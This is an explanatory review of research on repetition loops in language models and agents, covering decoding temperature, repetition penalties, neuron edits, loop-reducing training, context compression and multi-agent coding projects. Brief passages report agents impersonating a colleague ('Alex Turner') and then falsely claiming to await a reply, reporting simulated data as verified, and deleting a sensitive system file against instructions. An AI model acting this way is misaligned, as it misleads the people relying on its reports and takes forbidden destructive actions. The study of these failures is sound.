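| Temperature | Goes back | Takes the right branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
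| 2 | 23% | 15% |

The model has six options and no information that favours the right one, so the right branch gets at most one-sixth of the probability at any temperature. The training examples took that branch 70 percent of the time. A higher temperature therefore breaks the loop but doesn't give the model the information it needs to pick the right branch.

Pipis and colleagues saw the drawback of this in a version of the maze whose training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, so that the model could learn to explore. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal in 72 percent of mazes, while a perfect learner would almost always have reached it within the same token limit. The model's walks averaged 67 tokens, and the perfect learner's averaged 25. At high temperatures, the real student models had also largely stopped looping but still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

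### Returning to the same wrong branch

A model can also loop by moving forward and making the same mistake each time. In another version of the maze, the training walks chose a branch at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it was wrong. The ideal model would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close but gave some branches slightly higher probabilities, and the most probable branch at the hub stayed the same from one visit to the next about 80 percent of the time. Under greedy decoding, it therefore visited one branch about 12 times per maze on average and found the goal in only 44 percent of mazes. When sampling with some randomness, it succeeded in about 99 percent.

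The model's preference for a branch must come at least partly from something it learned in training, and not only from seeing in its own text that it had just taken that branch. Its second choice also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picks the second choice, so the model could not have been repeating a branch it had just taken.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the other one that errors in learning cause loops. Even a model that had learned the training walks perfectly would have five equally likely options at the hub, and it would loop if greedy decoding always broke the tie by picking the same branch. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to slightly favour unvisited branches, the model solved every maze under greedy decoding without revisiting a branch. Developers might therefore prevent some loops by choosing training examples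 in which a failure is followed by a new approach.

OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into a loop of this kind on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made an error that led to a last digit of 0, then wrote that this was impossible because the problem uses only the digits 1 to 8. It then started again, repeated the error and reached the same contradiction several more times. The teacher model corrected the mistake in all five of its greedy continuations from the first contradiction.

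The maze results come from a second round of training. A reader, Taehyun Kim, had found a fault in how the original experiments handled padding, the filler tokens that make training examples the same length. The main conclusions held after the correction.

### How a loop sustains itself

When a model repeats itself, the only text added to its context window between repetitions is its own output. (In an action loop, the agent also receives the result of its repeated call.) As the repetitions accumulate, the model assigns a higher probability to the next one. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the maze by making one training example in a thousand an endless walk between the start and the hub. These examples hardly changed how the model began its walks, but once it had gone back several times, the probability of going back again rose towards 100 percent. Ordinary training text may have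 a similar effect, because some pages repeat a phrase many times.

A better model can also get stuck in a loop that a weaker model started. Later in the problem about 22, the student kept repeating two sums, "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no". When the teacher continued from that point under greedy decoding, it repeated them too in all five attempts.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of a looping answer into 200 groups according to the model's internal numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings tended to fall into the same group. The answer began to cycle through the same few groups well before it repeated any sentence word for word, using new sentences that said much the same as earlier ones. This usually happened when the model was at an impasse and kept starting sentences with words such as "Wait" or "But".

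They also measured the model's attention, which normally goes mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, most of the attention goes to them. This makes the same words more probable, and each new repetition adds to the effect. This plausibly explains why a loop lasts, but the evidence is that attention and repetition rise together, which doesn't show that one causes the other. The maze experiment with added loops is better evidence of a cause because Pipis and colleagues changed the training data, though it shows the effect only in a toy model.

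If the meaning repeats first, software could in principle stop a loop before it starts. Duan and colleagues built a detector that gave a warning before 64 to 76 percent of sentence loops, usually more than a thousand tokens ahead. It also gave false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal answers. For one model, it caught 76 percent of loops and wrongly flagged 28 percent of normal answers. If 50 of every 1,000 answers looped, it would catch 38 and wrongly flag 266 others, so only one warning in eight would be correct.

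### When there is no way out

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculated how long a loop should last once it has begun. The chance that a model repeats the passage again is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose each token in a repeated 20-token sentence has reached a probability of 99.9 percent. The chance of another repetition is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent, so a model that samples freely would repeat the sentence about 50 more times on average, using about 1,000 tokens. At 99.999 percent per token, it would repeat the sentence about 5,000 times, using about 100,000 tokens.

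Top-p sampling can make it impossible to leave a loop. If the threshold is 90 percent and the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 90 percent, the program can choose only that token. Chen and Wang had eleven small open models read passages repeated up to 200 times. By the end, with top-p at 90 percent, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages, depending on the model, had no available token that would break the loop. With free sampling, every passage still had one.

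In ordinary use, however, the difference was modest. Chen and Wang asked two of the models for 360 structured outputs each, such as tables and lists. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 outputs from one model and 54 from the other looped until the token limit. Free sampling at the same temperature of 0.6 reduced the counts only to 53 and 40, because a model with a tiny chance of escaping a loop at each token is unlikely to escape within 3,000 tokens. Free sampling at temperature 1 reduced the counts to 24 and 0.

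### Editing a few neurons

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to remove loops by directly changing a model's internal numbers. They studied the four models of Google's open Gemma 4 family, which tend to loop when a user asks for a long factual list, such as every episode of a television series. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase exactly. In a soft loop, the numbering continues but the entries all become the same answer. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, gave mostly correct names for the first 47 and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

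To find which parts of a model to change, Lazaridis and colleagues recorded a looping answer, then switched off one layer at a time to see which layers most affected the probability of the repeated token. They then estimated the effect of individual neurons, the units of the small networks inside the layers, and tried changing the most promising ones. In E4B, they switched off three of 430,080 neurons. In the 31B model, they had to change 1,062. In the 26B model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, they switched off three subnetworks.

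They tested the edited models on prompts and random seeds that they had not used to choose the edits:

| Model | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| E4B | 18 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| 26B | 9 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| 31B | 13 of 96 | 3 of 96 |
| All four | 46 of 384 | 12 of 384 |

Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of the old ones, and all the loops occurred on those. The other two caused none even before the edits, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of task. Lazaridis and colleagues also made random edits of the same size for comparison. The chosen edits clearly did better than the random ones in E4B but not in the 26B model, where the small improvement could be due to chance.

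Editing the single neuron in the paper's title worked less well than the title suggests. Reversing its effect in E2B eliminated all 13 loops on the prompts the team had used to find it, but on the new test it reduced loops only from 6 to 4 of 96 and introduced three new ones. The E2B edit in the table changes two neurons. It removed more loops, but the edited model's lists covered about 70 percent of the required items instead of 80.

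When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed answers of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often fell into long cycles of self-correction. The 31B model spent thousands of tokens trying to name the sixth episode of *The Wire*, suggesting "The Detail", rejecting it, writing that it was looping, and starting again. The edits to suppress repetition removed much of the exact repetition, but the model often kept correcting itself in new words, which a program that looks only for repeated text would miss. The model probably keeps correcting itself because it can't recall the title, and suppressing repetition doesn't provide the missing fact.

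### Penalties for repetition

A simple remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of any token that has already appeared. A frequency penalty lowers it further with each use, while a presence penalty stays the same however often the token has appeared. These penalties don't require changing the model, but they also penalise words and symbols that a good answer needs to reuse.

Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong repetition penalty of 1.30 on the model E4B and asked for a program in Rust. The correct command "writeln!" had already appeared, so the model began to write "writable!", which doesn't exist. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code reached the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. In another answer, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 left the code intact and reduced some loops.

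Penalizing repetition also hurts performance in mathematics, because a derivation repeats the same symbols from line to line. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested three penalties on a small reasoning model. A frequency penalty cut its score on MATH500 from 90.8 to 43.8 percent. The presence penalty did much less damage and raised the score on GPQA from 43.4 to 48.5 percent, so the effect depends on both the penalty and the task.

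The DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") method penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already appeared. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. At the default settings, a two-token match divides the odds of the token that would continue it by about 2, a five-token match divides them by about 70, and a ten-token match practically rules that token out. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that DRY roughly halved repetition in open models with up to 120 billion parameters. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it did so without lowering scores on three standard tests, including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

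Chen and Wang found a larger drop in accuracy when they tested DRY on two smaller models, with losses of 2.5 to 14.2 points on GSM8K and MATH500. The studies used different models and settings, so both results could be correct, but DRY evidently makes some models worse at mathematics.

DRY also misses many loops in structured output. It restarts its count of repeated tokens after a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, to avoid penalising ordinary formatting. A list of short lines can therefore repeat forever without producing a long match. All 199 loops that Chen and Wang observed with DRY on had no more than seven tokens between such marks.

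They proposed penalising a continuation according to how many times it has already occurred, whatever its length. When this replaced DRY's penalty, one of 1,800 structured outputs looped until it reached the token limit, compared with 150 under DRY, and accuracy in mathematics stayed at its normal level. The new penalty still interferes when a user wants repetition. On a strict copying test, one model completed 126 of 160 tasks without any penalty, 76 with the new one and 29 with DRY.

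### Training models not to start a loop

In July 2026, Liquid AI, a developer of small language models, published a method called Antidoom, described in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. The software generates answers that loop and finds the first token of the first repetition, which is often a common word such as "So" or "Wait". It then trains the model to prefer up to 20 other plausible tokens at that point, while keeping the model's other probabilities nearly unchanged.

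Liquid AI reports that Antidoom reduced the rate of loops on hard mathematics and programming prompts from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rate under greedy decoding fell from 22.9 to 1 percent. Test scores also rose, probably because the models could finish answers that loops had cut short.

With the loops gone, both models did best at low temperatures and got worse near temperature 1. This fits the maze experiments. Much of the apparent benefit of high temperatures to these models' reasoning may have come from avoiding loops.

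These are a developer's results for its own method, but Lazaridis and colleagues have tested it independently. On 400 prompts, Antidoom eliminated all 181 loops that its own detector had found in Qwen3.5-4B, but 113 of those 181 answers still ran to the token limit without finishing. Training for longer brought some loops back and sharply lowered six of seven test scores, a danger that Liquid AI also warns about. On Gemma's E4B, the number of loops stayed at 18 of 96, possibly because the team had only about 2,000 training examples for that model, compared with 20,000 for Qwen.

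Other training methods can also harm reasoning. *One Byte, One Token* describes training that reduced the share of bad answers, mostly repetition and stuttering, from 11.9 to 0.2 percent. During this training, the model's accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7 to 80.7 percent, and changing the order of training raised it only to 92.7 percent.

### Cutting a loop off

Xie and colleagues instead let loops start, then cut them off. They split each chain of thought into paragraphs at its blank lines and counted a paragraph as "word salad" if it meant almost the same thing as an earlier one. When three reasoning models with up to eight billion parameters answered GPQA questions using greedy decoding, more than 55 percent of all tokens were in such paragraphs.

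According to one paper, a model is unlikely to escape a loop once the repetition begins. Results under greedy decoding support this. In the seven-billion-parameter model's answers to GPQA, 96 percent of paragraphs after a loop began were word salad. At temperature 0.6, the share was 43 percent on GPQA and 22 percent on MATH500, so these models often escaped when decoding allowed some randomness.

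The program Word Salad Chopper reads the model's internal numbers at each blank line and uses a simple classifier to judge whether the model is repeating itself. The classifier was right about 78 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the test and temperature. When it flags two paragraphs in a row as repetitive, the program deletes them and adds a prompt to finish the answer within a fixed number of tokens. On GSM8K problems at temperature 0.6, deleting the paragraphs without adding the prompt reduced the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 90 to 78 percent, and adding the prompt restored it.

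On GPQA, the method shortened this model's greedy answers by 54 percent, but accuracy fell from 45.0 to 42.4 percent. At temperature 0.6, it reduced token use by only 14 percent, and accuracy did not change. Some answers started looping again after the cut.

The classifier can detect repetition from the models' internal numbers because those numbers differ between normal and repetitive text. Xie and colleagues call the models "self-aware" for this reason, but almost any system that processes the two kinds of text differently would show such a difference. The experiment doesn't show that a model can use the difference to stop repeating itself.

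### What is known about the largest models

Nearly all the experiments on the causes of loops used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the maze experiments used far smaller ones. These experiments require a model's probabilities and internal numbers, which the companies with the strongest models don't provide. Size alone doesn't prevent loops, since Weidmann and colleagues found them in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, although less often than in smaller ones.

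Duan and colleagues provide some of the few measurements of commercial models. Their test, LoopBench, has 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi, with instructions not to skip any steps. They counted repeated digits separately from repeated statements:

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
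| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

For Gemini and Claude, 0.3 percent means two answers out of 700. Neither model looped on the AIME problems or on a sample of other difficult questions. Large commercial models of 2025 could therefore still loop, but mostly on long calculations that few people would ask them to write out. If a service returned only a summary of the model's reasoning, the count would miss any loop in the hidden part, so the true number of statement loops could be higher. *ExpConCAD* (2026), a study of models that turn descriptions into engineering designs, also suggests that large commercial models rarely loop. Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until its context window was full in 8.5 to 10 percent of cases, depending on the setup, while GPT-5 never did on the same task.

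Developers' instructions also show that larger models can loop. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page tells users not to use greedy decoding because it can cause "endless repetitions". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 may lead to looping, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Google gives no rates, but the warning matches the finding that small models loop more often as the temperature falls. Users have also reported loops in commercial products. One estimated in the forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* that loops affected 3 to 5 percent of logic and code answers.

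Outsiders can no longer repeat the temperature experiment on some newer models. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept such requests but ignore the setting, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. Nobody appears to have published loop rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Researchers could still count loops at the default settings, but a low rate wouldn't show whether the developers had corrected the errors in learning or only chosen settings that keep those errors from causing loops.

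## Recorded runs of agents that repeat their actions

In recorded runs, agents often repeat the same actions, even though the result of each tool call should give them a reason to try something else.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. In one run, the small open model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited online server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. The agent didn't mark it, so two more identical searches returned the same server. The agent marked the server as visited much later, though it could have done so after the first search.

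The task came from CodeGym, a collection of programming exercises that an agent solves through tool calls. Chen and colleagues gave each agent up to 30 turns on each of 300 tasks. In the compressed runs, whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens (1,400 for Gemini), the program kept the instructions and the six latest messages and had the same model summarise the rest. These are the shares of runs with at least one loop:

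| Model | Full history | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Compression made loops more common in every model here except Llama. Gemini's increase looks larger, from 33.1 to 61.9 percent, on the 139 tasks where the compressed run grew long enough to need a summary. But looping makes a run longer, so choosing tasks this way favours compressed runs that looped.

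### Forgetting, and failing to use what is known

An agent might repeat a call because it has lost the record of making it, or because it has the record and doesn't use it. To test the effect of losing the record, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose the next action for each of 300 compressed histories, eight times with the record of its latest completed call and eight times without. It repeated the call in 3.3 percent of the samples with the record and 48.8 percent of those without. In a related test, a one-line note about the call worked almost as well as the full record.

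Losing the record of an action can cause an agent to repeat it, but Qwen3-8B looped in 29 percent of runs even with its full history. This is consistent with the low repeat rate of 3.3 percent per step, because at that rate the chance of at least one repeat over 12 steps, about the length of an average run, is 33 percent.

With compression, 25.2 percent of runs repeated a call whose full text was still in the context window, and another 32.1 percent repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. Repeats of the first kind were no more common than in runs without compression, so the whole increase came from repeats of summarised calls. Some of those repeats may have been sensible, because making the call again may be the only way to recover a result that the summary left out.

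When the summaries included a list of actions already tried, the agent still looped in 62.7 percent of runs, slightly more than with ordinary summaries.

Newer models also repeat work after writing down the result. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer questions using files, databases and the web, with and without a working memory that the model rewrote after every step. One question was which of four exchanges had the mining firms with the highest average market value. Without the memory, GPT-5.5 answered in five to seven calls. With it, GPT-5.5 recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it.

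On that set of business questions, 42 percent of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 model calls with compression, and none did without it. Of the actions that GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4 repeated, 81 percent rechecked a value still in memory. Perhaps a bare note is weaker evidence for a result than the steps that produced it. Compression also made repeated actions more common in the group with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but that group's accuracy fell by only two points on average.

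These comparisons involve whole runs, which can diverge for many reasons. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, isolated the effect of a single summary. They saved the state of a set of simulated apps at 590 points where compression occurred, then let the agent continue from each point, sometimes with the recent history intact and sometimes with the summary. On the first action, the summary caused about 11 extra errors or blocked actions and about three extra repeats per 100 continuations. The effect on repeats grew at the second action.

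The agent could look up any lost information in the apps again. Deleting the oldest messages worked about as well as summarising them, except when the space was very small. In CodeGym, by contrast, deletion produced even more loops than summaries did. Min and colleagues suggest that summaries make it harder for an agent to keep track of where it is in a task, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate the effects of missing information from those of information the agent has but uses poorly.

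Summarising an agent's history can also reduce looping. Duan, Shieh and colleagues found in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* that an agent's actions become more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before it starts repeating itself. Summarising the history in response to the risk of a loop reduced the share of one coding model's runs that looped from 13.7 to 9.6 percent. A summary made then may remove the repetitive text that would sustain a loop, whereas one made only because the history is long may remove information the agent needs.

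### Training on the agent's own recovery

Chen and colleagues used the agent's loops to train it. For each loop in the training runs, their method takes the history just before the repeated call and pairs that call, as the bad action, with a good action, which is the first later one that was different and not itself a loop. In the server example, the bad action is the repeated search and the good action is the agent's later decision to mark the server. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and it can use recoveries from runs that ultimately failed.

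The training method, called direct preference optimization, makes this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(β × (g − b))

Here g is the change in the log-probability of the good action since training began, and b is the change for the bad one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.05. The quantity shrinks as g rises above b, so training can reduce it by making the recovery more likely or the repeat less likely. The model mainly learned to avoid the repeat. The average log-probability of the repeated calls fell from about −41 to −133, while that of the recoveries also fell slightly, from −44 to −51.

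| Model, with compression | Loops before | Loops after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

An agent can avoid loops by giving up early, and the trained Qwen3-8B did stop sooner, after 4.7 steps on average instead of 15. With a higher learning rate, it looped in only 0.7 percent of runs but stopped after 1.6 steps and solved fewer tasks. At the normal learning rate, stopping early seems to have done little harm. On the 164 tasks where the trained model usually answered within four steps, the trained and untrained models both solved the task in 30.1 percent of runs, but the untrained model took 13 steps on average. The trained model also looped less at every stage of a run, so shorter runs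 don't fully explain the drop in looping.

Reminding the agent that it was stuck didn't help in CodeGym, where 58.7 percent of runs still looped. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes a system for analysing genetic data, reports that a similar reminder stopped 12 of 14 loops. The reminder may have worked there because the model tended to repeat a call after it had finished its work and only had to write a summary. In CodeGym, a stuck agent often still has to find the right next action.

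### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often. With compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 percent of its looping runs and 12 percent of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed 85 percent of its looping runs and 68 percent of the others. But harder tasks could cause both the loops and the failures.

The training results give a rough test of whether loops cause failure. If loops caused the whole 17.2-point difference in success for Qwen3-8B, reducing them from 57.3 to 6.1 percent of runs should have raised success by about 9 points (0.512 × 17.2), but it rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2. Perhaps the larger model could solve more tasks once it stopped wasting turns, while the smaller one mostly lacked the ability.

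Other results from the same experiments make this explanation less certain. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the smaller model's loops instead of its own, it looped in only 9.3 percent of runs, but its success rate stayed at about 44 percent. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on loops from other kinds of task, its success rate rose to 31.3 percent even though it looped in 55.3 percent of CodeGym runs. Several of these figures come from a single run of 300 tasks, so their margin of error is about five points either way, but success evidently doesn't depend only on how often an agent loops.

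Chen and colleagues also tried blocking repeated calls. Instead of running them, the program returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of tasks with loops among the calls that ran fell to 5.7 percent, but the success rate stayed at about 25 percent. The agent still proposed a repeated call in 71 percent of tasks, and each proposal used up one of its turns.

Many runs succeed despite a loop. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined 1,294 successful runs by agents that operate software through the screen. It found loops in 21 percent of those with detailed instructions and 27 percent of those with brief ones. A loop therefore doesn't reliably predict failure. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) uses repetition as a signal that an agent may need help rather than as proof of failure.

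*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) controls for task difficulty by comparing coding agents' successful and failed runs on the same task. However, the runs come from different agents, which may differ in ability. The paper also examines 12 tasks that every agent failed, even though the correct fix needs at most ten changes to a single file.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Repeated actions and invalid commands usually resulted from an earlier mistake. Only 35 percent of these were new errors, compared with 69 percent of reasoning mistakes. The two AI judges that classified the mistakes agreed only moderately well, but the difference is large. Most loops probably result from an earlier error, though they can still turn a recoverable mistake into a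 failure by using up the remaining turns.

### Evidence that agents ignore

An agent that starts from a false belief could still recover if it noticed evidence against that belief. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (November 2026) checked 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, Claude read the full log, identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure and looked for anything that contradicted it.

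In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the log contained such evidence before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88 percent), the agents had the evidence but didn't act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 of the 60, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. A new plan typically changed the next action but not the false assumption that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. This may be why blocking exact repeats helps so little.

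The study also describes a previously published run in which an agent at a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The 72 percent figure has no comparison group, because the study covers only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain warnings that agents ignored. No person checked the evidence labels, although in 59 percent of the 88 runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the first mistake within one step of that label.

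Rahman and colleagues provide stronger evidence that agents miss their own errors, because human annotators located the first mistake in each run. Agents failed to solve the task in 69.5 percent of runs with such a mistake, and in 38.5 percent they never noticed it. Software agents overlooked their mistakes 76 percent of the time but still solved 72 percent of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed many of the mistakes. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of their tasks, probably because they had less feedback to confirm a fix.

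HORIZON, a test of how agents fail as tasks get longer, treats lost information and ignored information as separate kinds of failure. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. As the tasks grew longer, success held up fairly well at first and then fell sharply. Small errors could add up to such a drop without any new weakness, as they can in the Tower of Hanoi.

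They sorted the failures into seven types. "Memory limitation" means the information is no longer in the context window, as when an agent scrolling through a list of contributors loses the earlier entries. "Catastrophic forgetting" means the information is still there but the agent doesn't use it. In one example, an agent wrote and ran a script that deleted a sensitive system file, even though its earlier instructions not to modify such files were still in its context window.

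An AI judge assigned most of the labels. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are therefore reasonably consistent, but a log records only that an instruction was present, not why the model ignored it. The experiment that removed the record of one call is better evidence of cause because it changed nothing else in the history.

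### Loops caused by the surrounding program

Sometimes the program around a model keeps calling it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for this fault with IAL-Scan, a tool that analyzes an agent's source code without running it. IAL-Scan checks for cycles that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit on the number of rounds.

One example is a customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit the number of attempts, so if the model keeps returning nothing, the loop continues and the history grows each time. The model's empty answers start the loop, but a retry limit of a few lines of code would end it.

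Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public code repositories and got 74 warnings. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Unlimited retries accounted for 17, unlimited rounds of tool calls for 16, and unlimited turns in conversations between agents for 14. Many popular agent frameworks offer limits for these, but developers had left them out or put them where they didn't cover the whole cycle.

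The 47 projects are only 0.7 percent of those scanned. The true share could be higher, because the tool can miss faults and doesn't look for agents that make pointless calls within a proper limit. But a confirmed fault means only that the code permits an endless loop, not that anyone has seen one happen. In the server example, a limit on turns would have capped the cost but wouldn't have helped the agent find the right action.

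The surrounding program can also make it hard to tell what an agent did wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs in one public collection. In 25 of these, the program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed 21 of those 25 failures on one of the other agents, most often the one browsing the web.

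## Reports from large coding projects and long-running deployments

The program used to build Anthropic's C compiler also calls a model without limit, but on purpose. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a loop of a few lines that starts a new session of Claude Opus 4.6 whenever the last one ends. The loop has no stopping condition, although one agent ended its own loop by accidentally shutting down the program running it.

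A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for a processor. Sixteen agents wrote this compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and without internet access. It has 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000. It can compile the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) for three families of processors. It can also compile several databases and the game Doom, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

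The agents produced 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps 10 to 15 tokens, so about 99 percent of the output was something else, such as reasoning, commands, notes and code that an agent later replaced.

Each session started with no memory of earlier ones. If all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. Carlini told the agents to keep progress files, and an agent stuck on a bug would often list the approaches that had failed. Like a summary in context compression, these notes carry information forward, but they stay on disk, where agents in any later session can read them.

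### Sixteen agents on one bug

At first, each agent could work on a different failing test. But the Linux kernel was in effect one large test, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, making no more progress than a single agent would have.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established compiler known to handle the kernel correctly. A program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the program switched some of them back to GCC and tried again. If the new compiler had miscompiled one of 1,000 files, halving the set of suspect files each time would find it in about ten rounds. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both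 files in a particular pair, so finding them took a further search through pairs.

Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but attempts to fix the remaining faults still frequently broke something else.

Breaking old features can stop a project's progress even while agents keep making changes. Suppose each change adds one working feature and breaks b old ones on average, for a net gain of 1 − b. As a program grows, more of it depends on whatever part an agent edits, so b tends to rise. When b reaches 1, the program stops improving. Tests can keep b low by rejecting harmful changes, but then the agent has to find a change that passes all of them.

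Opus 4.6 couldn't solve some problems with the new compiler. Personal computers with x86 processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60 kilobytes, so the project uses GCC for that part. Even with all its optimizations on, the new compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimizations off.

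In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks AI is automating implementation, which makes design and judgment more important.

### Hundreds of agents building a browser

A month earlier, the coding-tool company Cursor had reported a larger experiment. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes hundreds of agents that spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin mentions trillions of tokens but gives no cost.

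In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor then removed the locks, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work continued for long periods without progress. A check for identical tool calls would miss this, because every edit was different.

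The design that worked gave agents separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and each worker completed only its own task. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin writes that agents still sometimes ran for far too long and needed periodic restarts to counter "drift and tunnel vision".

The browser worked but had visible flaws. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reposts Simon Willison's description of a garbled tab name and a Google homepage with badly styled buttons, one of them near a huge plus icon.

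### Bigger projects later in 2026

In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) describes another browser, which Claude had been writing for seven weeks by 20 November. It has about 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 lines of tests. Rašić, a software developer who doesn't read Rust, has never looked at the code and leaves every technical decision to the model. The work uses only the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription, but would have cost about $7,000 to $10,000 at the normal price per token.

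In the first few days, agents working in parallel edited the same files and used up tokens resolving the conflicts. Rašić then allowed only one task at a time, each finished and tested before the next began, and the project has gone smoothly since. The main model, Claude Opus 5.5, is several versions newer than the one that built the compiler, so the change of model may explain as much of the improvement over that project as the slower method does.

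Rašić uses the browser to read websites, but it handles complex web applications poorly and keeps no data after it closes. He hasn't run into a maintenance problem yet, which is encouraging, but he has tested it mainly on sites he chose, so problems elsewhere could go unnoticed.

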